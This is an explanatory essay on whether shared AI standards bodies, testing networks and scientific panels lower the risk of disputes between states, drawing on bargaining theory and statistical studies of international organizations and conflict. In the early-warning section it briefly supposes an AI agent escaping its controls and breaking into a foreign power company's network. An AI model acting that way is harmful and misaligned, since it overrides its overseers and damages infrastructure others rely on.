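# Does taking part in international AI standards and testing bodies lower the risk of disputes between states?

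## What are these bodies, and what counts as an AI-related dispute?

Governments write technical standards for artificial intelligence together, and since 2024 some of them have also tested advanced AI models together. Nobody has measured whether sharing AI standards and testing bodies makes disputes between states less frequent or less serious. The question matters more than it did a few years ago because the bodies are multiplying, partly along political lines. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this growth over a few weeks. In June 2026, ten new partners joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In early July, the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Later that month, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish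 a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

### Standards organizations

A standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, measure or manage something, and companies usually follow it by choice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* lists 49 participating members and 26 observers as of September 2025, about 15% more than in the previous plan.

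These members are national standards bodies, one per country, which are not quite the same as states. The American seat belongs to ANSI, a private non-profit organization, and ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) names an information technology standards committee, not a ministry, as administrator of the US advisory group to the parent committee. China's seat belongs to a state agency, the Standardization Administration of China, but Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* describes a system that mixes state initiatives with market participation, in which the government coordinates but is no longer the sole decision-maker.

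ISO/IEC JTC 1's list of officers (2024) includes an American chair for SC 42 and a Chinese convener for one of its working groups. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Shared leadership does not rule out conflict, however. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, saw possible threats to standards organizations generally in both China's push for a deeper role in them and an American overreaction to that push.

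Experts draft standards in SC 42's working groups, and the national bodies then vote on them. Under ISO's general rules, a draft international standard needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. The committee seeks agreement on everyday business. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treats unanimity as the default and notes only the exceptions.

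AI standards are not legally binding by themselves. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) classify standards, certifications and codes of conduct as "soft law", as opposed to the statutes and regulations that governments enforce. A standard gains legal force when a law refers to it. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage governments to use standards this way, since the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist.

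Three other standards organizations work on AI, and they differ mostly in who has the seats:

- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency. States are its members, and companies and universities take part alongside them. Its standards become mandatory only where national law adopts them. Tanner and colleagues mention a July 2026 workshop on AI testing that built on the work of one of its study groups on benchmarking.
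- IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Individuals or companies vote on its standards, a draft needs 75% approval, and governments have no seats as such.
- CEN and CENELEC bring together the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries. Their standards come closest to binding. Once the European Commission has cited one in support of the EU's AI Act, a company that follows it enjoys a legal presumption that it complies with the matching part of the law.

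Neither the United States nor China belongs to the European committees, but non-members can still talk to them. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reports exchanges between its AI committee and Chinese standards bodies at the Shanghai conference in July.

### Testing networks

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Several governments have set up bodies, usually called "AI safety institutes" or something similar, to evaluate advanced models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links these bodies. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was renamed in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

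The membership has not changed since the launch and does not include China. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, a July 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes cannot compel anyone to act. Its mission statement (2024) sets out no voting rule and describes what members "plan" and "intend" to do, often "as appropriate". Members run joint tests and write guidance. The first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), advises independent evaluators on how to choose and run automatically graded tests. It does not cover attempts to break a model's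 safeguards, tests of AI agents, or the interpretation of results. The document aims to build trust in AI systems so that businesses and governments will adopt them with confidence; easing tension between states is not part of its stated purpose. National interests also remain part of the Network's discussions. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

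### Scientific panels

Scientific panels review research and report on it, but they don't write standards or test models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. The experts gave only technical feedback, the chair has final responsibility for the text, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, although researchers at American universities helped write the report.

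The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records 117 votes in favour of their appointment and two against, from Paraguay and the United States. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, but the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists two members from the United States, as well as two from China. The report does not recommend policy.

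The table gives American and Chinese participation according to the latest membership records, most of them from between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Body | Who has the seats | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | Yes | Yes |
| ITU | States, with companies alongside | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE | Individuals and companies | No state seat; Americans take part | No state seat; Chinese engineers and firms take part |
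| CEN and CENELEC | European national bodies | No | No |
| The Network | Governments' AI institutes | Yes | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* advisory panel | Experts nominated by governments and organizations | Not on the published list | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Individuals | Two experts; the government voted against | Two experts |

The United States and China both take part in bodies that produce voluntary standards or summaries of research, but they are not both in the Network, the only body in the table whose members jointly test advanced models.

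### A ladder of disputes

An AI-related dispute is an open clash between governments over AI. A complaint in a trade committee and a threat of air strikes both qualify. Because a body that helps with the first may be useless against the second, it helps to sort disputes by severity.

Technical disagreement is the lowest level, and it is not yet a dispute. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that when Network members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, they agreed that templates for reporting test results could be useful. They did not agree on how flexible the templates should be, but no one's exports or security depended on the answer.

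The next level of dispute is a formal trade complaint. A WTO member that objects to another's regulation can raise a "specific trade concern" in committee, a much milder step than a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act could prompt such a complaint because it sets conditions for foreign developers who want to sell in Europe. Azevedo (2025) uses the Act as a case study of how AI regulation fares in the WTO system.

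Export controls and sanctions are more serious than trade complaints, because one state is trying to deny another a capability rather than only asking it to change a rule. In October 2022, for example, the US government restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China.

The next rung is public accusation. When the General Assembly voted on the UN panel in February 2026, Ukraine abstained. Its representative said that the expert Russia had nominated had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The order of these two rungs is debatable, because a chip embargo harms its target far more than a speech does. But an accusation alleges bad faith, and a government cannot easily take that back.

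The most serious AI-related disputes involve a threat of military force. For example, one state might warn that it would bomb a rival's data centre unless the rival stopped training a certain model. Researchers who study conflict statistically would call that a militarized dispute, meaning a case in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Even harsh sanctions do not count, and neither does espionage. Statistical findings about militarized disputes are therefore not direct evidence about trade complaints or chip controls.

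What a body can do about a dispute depends on what caused it. Two institutes may report different scores for the same model only because one used prompts that suited it badly. The Network's guidance addresses this problem. It recommends keeping scoring rules constant across models and explains when to vary prompts to bring out what a model can do. If a disagreement comes from a difference in method, agreeing on one method should end it. A common international standard could similarly help with trade complaints by giving regulators less to disagree about.

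The chip controls have a different kind of cause. The US government does not want China to have certain capabilities, and measuring those capabilities better would not change that. Ukraine's objection stemmed from a war that began long before the panel existed; if anything, the panel gave Ukraine an occasion to raise it. The people who could make or withdraw military threats do not sit on standards committees, and military matters are often outside the committees' remit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate evaluation and verification and gives mutual trust as one of its aims, but it does not examine military AI.

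Even for trade disputes, the effect is uncertain. Lachmann (2025) uses a database of digital trade concerns at the WTO and finds a growing number of cases that do not fit the usual view that committee discussions defuse tension. China, the EU and the United States are prominent in these cases, and AI is among the contentious subjects. The apparent effect also depends on whether one counts complaints or lawsuits, because a committee that makes complaining easy may produce more complaints and fewer lawsuits.

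### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that shared bodies keep the peace may mean any of three things.

The first view is that membership itself lowers the risk of disputes, perhaps because officials get to know each other or because a government dislikes attacking a fellow member. If so, it makes sense to bring a rival into a body even if that body achieves very little.

The second possibility is that the body's work lowers the risk. If so, an idle committee would not lower it, whoever its members were, and states outside the body might benefit if they could use the results. The Network publishes its guidance, so an evaluator in Shanghai can follow it as easily as one in Seoul.

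The third claim is that friendly states join. On this account, the body has no influence on disputes, and members quarrel less because they were already on good terms. The Network's early history fits this reading, since governments were choosing their partners. Italy and Germany had signed its founding document and looked like candidates, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* recounts that two members of the US cabinet announced in September 2024 that the last initial place would go to Kenya.

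When the third claim is true, membership can look effective even if it does nothing. Researchers call this a selection effect. Suppose there are 100 pairs of states, 50 friendly and 50 hostile. In any year, a friendly pair has a 2% chance of a dispute and a hostile pair has a 20% chance. Now suppose 40 of the friendly pairs and 10 of the hostile pairs join a body that has no influence on disputes. The 50 pairs inside would have an expected 2.8 disputes a year (0.8 from the friendly pairs and 2 from the hostile ones), and the 50 pairs outside would have 8.2. Members would therefore have about a third as many disputes as non-members.

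The remedy is to compare friendly pairs with friendly pairs and hostile pairs with hostile pairs. In the example, friendly pairs have disputes at a 2% rate and hostile pairs at a 20% rate, whether they are inside or outside the body, so the apparent benefit disappears. Real friendliness is much harder to observe than in the example, and it changes over time. Two governments whose relations are warming may join a body and stop quarrelling for the same underlying reason. The bias can also make a body that helps look useless, or even harmful, if the states with the most to fight about are the ones that join.

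The Network's members were on good terms with one another when they joined, so it has no hostile pairs to compare with those outside it. SC 42 does have such pairs, including the United States and China. But statistical studies of conflict usually count shared membership of intergovernmental organizations, meaning standing bodies whose members are states. Such a study would include the ITU but leave out SC 42, whose members are standards bodies.

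## How could shared standards and testing prevent a dispute?

Wars, sanctions and lawsuits cause losses that two governments could usually have avoided by agreeing on the same outcome beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that any explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to find a deal they both preferred, and not only that a government hoped to gain from fighting.

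Fearon arrives at two main reasons. One is private information, meaning what one state knows about its own strength or intentions and its rival does not, combined with the temptation to bluff about it. The other is a commitment problem: a deal exists, but one side would have a reason to break it later, and both sides know this. (Some issues may also be impossible to divide, but Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually add money or concessions on other matters.)

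If a shared AI body prevents disputes, it probably does so by easing one of these problems. The reasoning also applies to disputes other than war. Fearon notes that legal scholars explain costly lawsuits in the same way, so the "chance of winning" below could be the chance of winning a trade case.

### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Suppose that states A and B both want something worth 1, which they could split in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side suffers damage worth 0.1. A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight and will not settle for less. B thinks A's chance is only 0.4 and its own is 0.6, so B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight. Since B will therefore concede at most 0.5 to A, no split satisfies both.

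Now suppose that the two states test their systems together and the results bring their estimates closer. A lowers its estimate of its chance of winning to 0.6, and B raises its estimate of A's chance to 0.5. A will now accept a share of 0.5 or more, and B will concede up to 0.6, so both would accept any share for A between 0.5 and 0.6. They still disagree about A's chance of winning, but the gap between their estimates is smaller than what they would together lose by fighting.

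The general rule is short. Let *a* be A's estimate of its own chance, *b* be B's estimate of A's chance, and *c* and *d* be the costs to A and B. A demands at least *a* − *c*, and B concedes at most *b* + *d*. These beliefs rule out a deal when

*a* − *b* > *c* + *d*

or, in words, when the gap between the estimates exceeds the summed costs. In the example, the gap was 0.3 before the testing and 0.1 afterwards, and the costs came to 0.2 throughout.

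Disputes are therefore harder to prevent when each side has little to lose from them. If each side lost only 0.02 by fighting, the gap of 0.1 that remained after the testing would still rule out a deal. A trade complaint does far less damage to both sides than a war, so small differences of opinion are enough to set one off, and a shared test would have to bring the two governments' views very close together to prevent it.

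Fearon argues that the two sides can't credibly tell each other what they know, because a weak side can claim to be strong as easily as a strong one can. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be strong, B would always claim to be strong, and A would learn nothing from the claim.

Fearon illustrates the difficulty with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even, provided Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own recent military reforms. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it intended to win.

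Some AI capabilities become less useful once a state proves it has them. For example, a state might have a model that can break into a rival's military networks. The convincing way to prove it would be to show the rival the flaws the model had found, and the rival would then fix them. Joint testing has a better chance of preventing a dispute when it covers abilities that remain useful after everyone knows about them.

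Tests of AI models also cannot reveal every kind of private information. A may know exactly how strong B is but not how much B cares about the matter in dispute. In Fearon's model, A's best choice is then often to demand a little more than is safe and accept some risk of war.

### When a deal would not last

The commitment problem can cause a war even when neither state is hiding anything. Suppose the prize now yields 1 every year, and both states value next year's yield at 90% of this year's. Owning the prize forever is then worth 10. A and B currently have equal chances of winning a war, and fighting would reduce B's payoff by 1. Next year, A's chance of winning will rise to 80% and stay there.

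If B attacks now, it can expect half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If B waits, a war will be worth only 1 to it (a fifth of 10, minus 1), so from next year A can leave B with as little as 0.1 a year. Even if A gives B all of this year's prize, peace is worth only 1.9 to B (1 now, plus 0.9 for all later years), so B attacks now.

An even split every year would have been worth 5 to each side, and both would have preferred it to war. But A would have good reason to abandon the split once it was stronger, and B knows that. As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than a later attack.

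Better measurement doesn't help here, since the two states already agree on all the numbers. This is troubling for AI because one country could pull ahead quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that both causes, especially commitment problems, raise the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it. In some models of AI races, better information can even increase the danger.

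A shared body could ease a commitment problem if it could hold A to its promise or at least detect a breach early enough for B to respond. Fearon mentions another solution, in which the rising state transfers some of the sources of its power. In AI, that might mean sharing chips or access to the best models, neither of which a standards committee can provide.

### What a shared body can contribute

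Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued early and in detail that international standards could build trust between competitors in AI. Cihon worried that countries would attract AI companies by keeping their rules lax, leading to a race to the bottom. Standards could help by spreading good practices, making development more efficient, and building trust among states and laboratories. A standards body gives opponents somewhere to reconcile their views. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard also tells outsiders something about its practices without giving them full access.

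This argument concerned trust, which is only one of the things that affect whether governments quarrel. Cihon also warned that AI standards work could become contentious, as standards work had in telecommunications. Five years later, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considered the idea for government testing bodies. It notes that people who call for safety standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) often don't make clear which kind of standard they want.

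On the bargaining account, a shared body might prevent a dispute in at least six ways, each of which depends on something the body may lack.

#### Common measurement

Suppose a regulator blocks a foreign model because it failed a local safety test, but the institute in the developer's own country passed it. If the two governments had agreed on one test, a pass would remove the justification for the ban, and a fail would give the developer's government less reason to object. This only works if the dispute is really about the test result, because a regulator that wants to protect a local company will find another reason to block the model.

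The governments also have to negotiate which test to use. Keohane and Martin (1995) point out in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that states can usually cooperate in more than one way and that each way favours different states. An institution can help by making one option the obvious choice.

Some standards need no policing once everyone has adopted them. Cihon calls these "network standards". A phone is more useful if it can call other phones, for example, so nobody gains by abandoning the shared standard. But a developer can save money by ignoring a standard that requires costly safety precautions. Cihon calls this type "enforced", and it needs audits, regulators or customers who insist on it.

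#### Verification

Verification means checking by agreed means that a state's or developer's claim is true. If a government says that it has stopped training a certain kind of model, its rival would want to look at records from the data centres. That access must reveal little more than whether the claim is true. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, shows how negotiators can limit what an inspector learns. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries only sensors of the agreed types and resolutions (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

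Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of AI safety research by how risky it would be for rivals to work on them together. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to plant a backdoor. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. That is encouraging, but they compared only the risks and did not try to measure the benefits. Developing an inspection method with a rival is also much easier than letting the rival use it.

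#### Early warning

If an AI agent run by a company in country A escaped its controls and broke into a power company's network in country B, B could see it as an attack by A. A message from A's government might prevent retaliation, as long as A knew what had happened, was willing to admit it and could reach the right people in B within hours.

A must also be believable, because a government that had launched the attack on purpose would also call it an accident. A therefore needs to support its message with evidence, such as the agent's activity logs.

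Rivals can sometimes go further and make accidents less likely. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. An AI safety technique might be harder to separate from the model it protects. Bucknall and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers, improves a model's performance as well as its safety.

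#### A procedure for complaints

A complaints procedure lets a government pursue a grievance without retaliating. It works only if the rules are clear enough to argue about and governments would rather lose a case than leave the system. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives its members such a procedure.

Cihon lists several gaps in this route. The agreement covers products and related processes, so it doesn't reach basic AI research. Scholars disagree about whether it applies to digital goods with no physical form. Governments may also depart from international standards to address urgent safety or national security problems, though they must notify the WTO and justify the departure. This exception matters most for preventing disputes, because governments tend to describe their most serious AI disputes as matters of national security.

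#### Working contact between officials

People who meet regularly can clear up a misunderstanding before it reaches a minister. If a tester in Tokyo gets an alarming result from a British model, a call to a colleague in London may reveal that they used different versions.

By Fearon's reasoning, private reassurances should be worth little when the speaker could gain by lying. But Fearon allows an exception for states that deal with each other repeatedly in similar situations, because they have a reputation for honesty to protect. So the contact has to last, even when relations are bad and governments are most tempted to cut it off. Participants also need access to the people who make decisions. A software company's engineer on a standards committee may know her Chinese counterpart well and still be unable to tell him anything about American export policy.

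#### Costly signals

A government may want to show that it means no harm. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if a state with different intentions would hesitate to send it. His examples, such as mobilizing troops, are signals of resolve, but the same test applies to signals of restraint.

Suppose that a state gains 5 points in goodwill by appearing cooperative. It loses 1 point by joining a voluntary body, whether or not it is hiding a dangerous project, so both kinds of state join and observers learn nothing. If it opened its data centres to foreign inspectors, an honest state might lose 2 points in secrecy and a dishonest one 10, because the inspectors would find the project, so only the honest state opens them. Observers can therefore tell the two apart only by an act that does much more harm to the state with something to hide, and joining a body that makes few demands does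 not.

### Does technical cooperation spread into politics?

The mechanisms above work on one dispute at a time, while functionalism, an older school of thought, offers a way to build peace more broadly. Its founder, David Mitrany, argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that states should start with agencies that meet particular shared needs, such as transport or health, instead of a political union. As people came to rely on these agencies, fighting would make less sense.

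Ernst Haas, a political scientist who studied European integration, thought this would not happen by itself. Cooperation in one field had to create problems that governments could solve only by cooperating in the next, and interest groups and officials had to see an advantage in taking that step. He called the process "spillover". In AI, it might begin with a shared definition of a serious incident. Governments could then report incidents to one another, and after a few reports some would want to check whether the others were leaving anything out.

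Cihon similarly argues that an early agreement on definitions or measurement can prepare the way for a stricter one. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol, which governments around the world adopted and enforced. But ozone-depleting chemicals were not a source of military power, and DuPont, a major chemical company, lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same rules it faced at home. Leading AI states do not seem to have a comparable interest in binding themselves.

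*Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a reassessment of Mitrany, makes a more basic criticism of *A Working Peace System*. It finds his view of how states behave too rational, and objects that his argument implies that experts can resolve political conflicts by debating them.

A more modest theory is that experts influence what governments think they want. *Introduction* (Peter Haas, 1992) opens a journal issue on "epistemic communities", networks of specialists with recognized expertise that bears on policy. Politicians who face a complicated and uncertain problem turn to these specialists for advice. The essay describes how the specialists explain causes and effects, help states identify their interests, and pick out points for negotiation.

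In a 1992 study of nuclear arms control (*International Organization*, volume 46, number 1), Emanuel Adler argues that American scientists and strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, that the US government adopted it, and that Soviet leaders came to share enough of it to sign a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972.

The AI bodies could plausibly do something similar. If American and Chinese researchers came to agree on which model behaviours are dangerous, their governments might discover a common interest that neither had recognized. However, the evidence for the theory is thin. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the theory had developed little since 1992 and that most of the research focused narrowly on groups of scientists, often in single cases. Single cases can show that experts are able to change a government's mind, but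 not how often they try and fail.

### The realist reply

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that any of this makes much difference. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests, and that institutions "largely mirror the distribution of power in the system". On this view, the balance of power between the two superpowers, not NATO, kept the peace in Cold War Europe, and NATO was an American tool for managing that balance. Mearsheimer adds that the European great powers still went to war in 1914 after cooperating a great deal over the previous forty years.

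Mearsheimer names two obstacles to cooperation. States fear others will cheat, and they worry about who gains more. The second concern could hinder joint testing. If American and Chinese institutes both learned how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, both countries might be safer, but the United States could still refuse if it thought China had more to learn. China's absence from the Network fits this realist account fairly well.

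Keohane and Martin responded directly to Mearsheimer, observing that he had expected NATO and the European Community to weaken after the Cold War, but both were taking in new members by 1995. They also ask why governments would spend so much on institutions that do nothing. They claim only that institutions matter in combination with power, and that the test is whether institutions make a difference after accounting for power and interests. Statistical studies of shared membership attempt that test. Keohane and Martin expect the main benefit to come from information, and they see no reason why it should be limited to economic matters. A government that knows more about a rival's intentions has less need to plan for the worst.

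This is the stronger position, partly because it is a narrower claim. Fearon's model shows how information could prevent a fight between states that care only about their own interests, so the position doesn't depend on committees making governments friendlier. But Keohane and Martin concede that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests conflict completely. They also cite research suggesting that worries about relative gains fade when more than two states are involved or when the joint benefits are large. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else at the frontier of AI, which makes it close to a two-state contest. For those worries to fade, the joint benefits would have to be large, and both governments would have to believe they were.

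### What membership supplies by itself

Working contact is the only mechanism that comes almost automatically with membership, and only between the people who attend. Membership also brings a complaints procedure if the body's rules include one. The WTO has such a procedure, while a seat on an AI standards committee mainly gives a country a say in the standards.

Common measurement requires members to agree on a method and use it. A joint test also requires access to the same models. Outsiders who follow a published method may still not trust results they had no part in producing.

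The other three mechanisms need much more. Early warning requires someone with a duty to report incidents and someone else to receive the reports. Verification requires rights of access to data centres, models or records, and inspectors whom both sides accept. A convincing signal of good intent usually requires granting similar access. These three mechanisms also bear most directly on military threats, and a voluntary body cannot supply them unless its members give it the data or the powers.

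## Do states that share more organizations fight less?

Political scientists have been testing whether shared organizations reduce conflict since the 1960s. They usually count the intergovernmental organizations two states share, then look at how often those states have militarized disputes with each other. Researchers call a pair of states a dyad, and one pair observed for one year a dyad-year.

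In an early study, published in 1967 by the political scientist Bruce Russett, pairs of states that shared many memberships in international organizations fought more often than other pairs. This is probably because neighbours join the same regional organizations and also have borders to fight over.

### Counting memberships

Three decades later, Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998) returned to the question with better data in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*. They studied pairs of states that shared a border or included a major power, using nearly 20,000 dyad-years from 1950 to 1985. They tested whether shared memberships still made a difference after controlling for borders, alliances, relative power, economic growth, trade and democracy.

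Two neighbouring states that were average in other respects had an estimated 9.3% chance of a militarized dispute in any year. Raising the number of organizations they shared by one standard deviation, a measure of how much pairs typically differ, lowered that chance to 7.2%, a fall of 23%. An alliance was associated with a 37% fall, and full democracy in both states with a 35% fall.

However, the published coefficient implies that a standard deviation was about 17 organizations, when the average pair shared 33. By the same arithmetic, one more organization would have lowered the chance of a dispute from 9.3% to about 9.2%. Russett and colleagues also gave every organization equal weight, so the ITU counted as much as NATO. They knew that organizations differ but thought any weighting would be arbitrary.

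Russett and colleagues also knew that peace might lead to shared membership instead of the other way round, so they ran a second analysis to explain how many organizations a pair of states shared. Pairs that had clashed the year before shared about two fewer than otherwise expected, while allies shared between seven and eight more. The researchers concluded that peace and shared membership probably promote each other.

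This is plausible, but the evidence for the first half of the circle is weaker than it looks. The researchers' main safeguard was to compare disputes with memberships one year earlier, but governments that expect trouble can start avoiding each other long before that. The researchers also tried three methods of estimating effects in both directions at once, but the results disagreed even about whether the effects were positive or negative, so they relied on the one-year lag.

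The Cold War is another difficulty, because only about a tenth of the organizations were open to nearly all states, and many of the rest existed to bind one bloc together. The United States and Communist China shared no organizations before 1971. Controlling for alliances only partly solves this problem, because two states can be on the same side without a treaty.

#### The trouble with long peace

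Sweden and Norway have been at peace for so long that another quiet year adds almost no new information, but a simple regression counts each year as independent evidence. Researchers usually correct for this by controlling for the number of years since the pair's last dispute. Russett and colleagues report in a footnote that adding this control strengthened their result for shared memberships.

Later researchers used other samples and got different answers. Kinne (2013), in *IGO membership, network convergence, and credible signaling in militarized disputes*, included all independent states from 1970 to 2000. After controlling for years of peace, he found that states that shared more organizations were more likely to start disputes with each other. Shannon, Morey and Boehmke, in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, looked at neighbours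 and major powers from 1950 to 2000 and found that shared organizations had no significant effect on whether a dispute began.

Shannon and colleagues also show that the result depends on how past peace is controlled for. When they replaced the years since a pair's last dispute with the number of years since 1950, shared memberships appeared to prevent disputes. When they included both measures, the effect disappeared again.

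The 23% figure is too fragile to show that membership in itself prevents conflict, but these findings don't prove that organizations are useless. If membership helped produce the years of peace, controlling for those years removes part of its effect. Kinne's result also doesn't necessarily mean that organizations provoke fights, since states sometimes join a body because they don't get along.

### What kind of organization?

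Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, thought that researchers had been counting too many things as one. Like Fearon, they treated war as a failure of bargaining, and they saw no reason for a body to prevent war unless it could affect the bargaining. They therefore sorted organizations by what their institutions could do:

- A minimal organization holds meetings and may have a small secretariat that does research or collects information.
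- A structured organization has an assembly, executive or bureaucracy that can carry out policy, and formal rules for doing so.
- An interventionist organization can also mediate or rule on disputes, or put pressure on its members, for example by withholding loans.

They also recorded each organization's purpose and how far its members were at odds. Their data covered 1950 to 1991 and about 110,000 dyad-years, several times as many as the 1998 study used.

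Shared membership in minimal organizations had no significant effect on militarized disputes. Greater shared membership in structured organizations was associated with 12% fewer disputes, and greater shared membership in interventionist organizations with a security mandate was associated with 22% fewer. Disagreement among an organization's major-power members was associated with about 15% more disputes.

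These percentages apply to a very small risk. The base rate was 0.0018, or 18 disputes per 10,000 dyad-years, so a 12% reduction means about two fewer disputes per 10,000. In the 1998 study, a 23% reduction meant 210 fewer per 10,000. The percentage is only about twice as large, but the absolute reduction is about a hundred times as large, because Russett and colleagues were describing neighbours, who fight far more often than the average pair of states.

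The 22% figure also rests on only five organizations. Shannon and colleagues reused the category of highly institutionalized security organizations, which they list as the European Union, NATO, the United Nations, the Warsaw Treaty Organization (the Soviet-led alliance) and the Western European Union (a defence body that has since closed). It is hard to tell whether such organizations prevent fights through their institutions or because most of them are made up of allies.

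Even a strong organization can fail to improve a bad relationship much. NATO's secretary-general helped mediate between Greece and Turkey, both members, over Cyprus in 1967, but they were still clashing decades later. Shannon and colleagues found that disputes between democracies lasted an average of 155 days after 1992, compared with 128 days for disputes between other pairs of states. Without Greece and Turkey, the average for democracies fell to 130 days.

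Still, the 2004 study explained why simply counting shared organizations gives such unstable results, since most of those organizations may do nothing to reduce conflict. It also made the selection problem more pressing, because the organizations that seemed to work best were the hardest to join.

### Who gets in?

Russett himself later helped document this problem in *Screening out Risk* (Donno, Metzger and Russett, 2015), which examined states and the organizations they might have joined between 1951 and 2000. States that posed a greater security risk were less likely to be members. Highly institutionalized organizations and those with a security mandate were especially selective.

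Those kinds of organization had looked most effective in 2004. Boehmer and colleagues had controlled for how involved countries were in international affairs generally, but a country can be very active abroad and still be a danger to its neighbours.

A small amount of screening could produce a 12% difference. Suppose that one pair of states in ten is risky and has 90 disputes per 10,000 dyad-years, while the other pairs have 10. The average is then 18, as in the 2004 data. If an organization's entry rules reduce the share of risky pairs among its members from 10% to a little over 7%, its members will have 12% fewer disputes than average, even if the organization does nothing after admitting them. Statistical controls reduce this bias only to the extent that they measure what the admitting governments knew about the applicant.

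States also choose how strong to make an organization. Bae and Moon (2025), in *Regime-type composition of an intergovernmental organization and dispute settlement mechanisms*, use data from 1950 to 2019 to argue that organizations made up mainly of authoritarian states have little incentive to create or keep strong dispute settlement procedures. If democracies are both more peaceful with one another and more willing to submit to a tribunal, the tribunal will look more effective than it is. To isolate the tribunal's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar groups of states that ended up with different institutions for unrelated reasons.

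There are rival explanations besides selection. In *International Organization Membership and Militarized Conflict*, for example, Voeten (2016) starts from how organizations distribute the gains from cooperation.

A government cannot read the 12% or 22% as the benefit it would get from admitting a rival, because the rivals that existing members turned away are largely missing from the data on members. Those are the cases the government would most like to know about. An organization can still be useful to the friendly states that screen its members.

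### Does it matter who else belongs?

The studies of network ties start from the observation that an organization with 30 members connects each member to 29 others. Two states can therefore share several organizations and still be connected to different sets of states overall.

Kinne uses Venezuela as an example. Among four organizations he picks, it shares two with Colombia and two with Iran, so the two relationships look equally close if we only count shared organizations. But Colombia also shares those organizations with Venezuela's main partners, including Mexico, Jamaica and Cuba, while Iran has fewer of these ties. Kinne measures how similar two states' sets of partners are, on a scale from −1 to 1, and then how much that similarity changes over time. He calls a rise in similarity "network convergence".

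Kinne treats convergence as a signal that is credible because it is hard to send. Joining one body is usually easy, but a state that rearranges its memberships across many bodies must negotiate for years, give up some freedom of action and risk annoying old friends. Existing partners also screen newcomers, and other states can learn something about a newcomer from their willingness to work with it.

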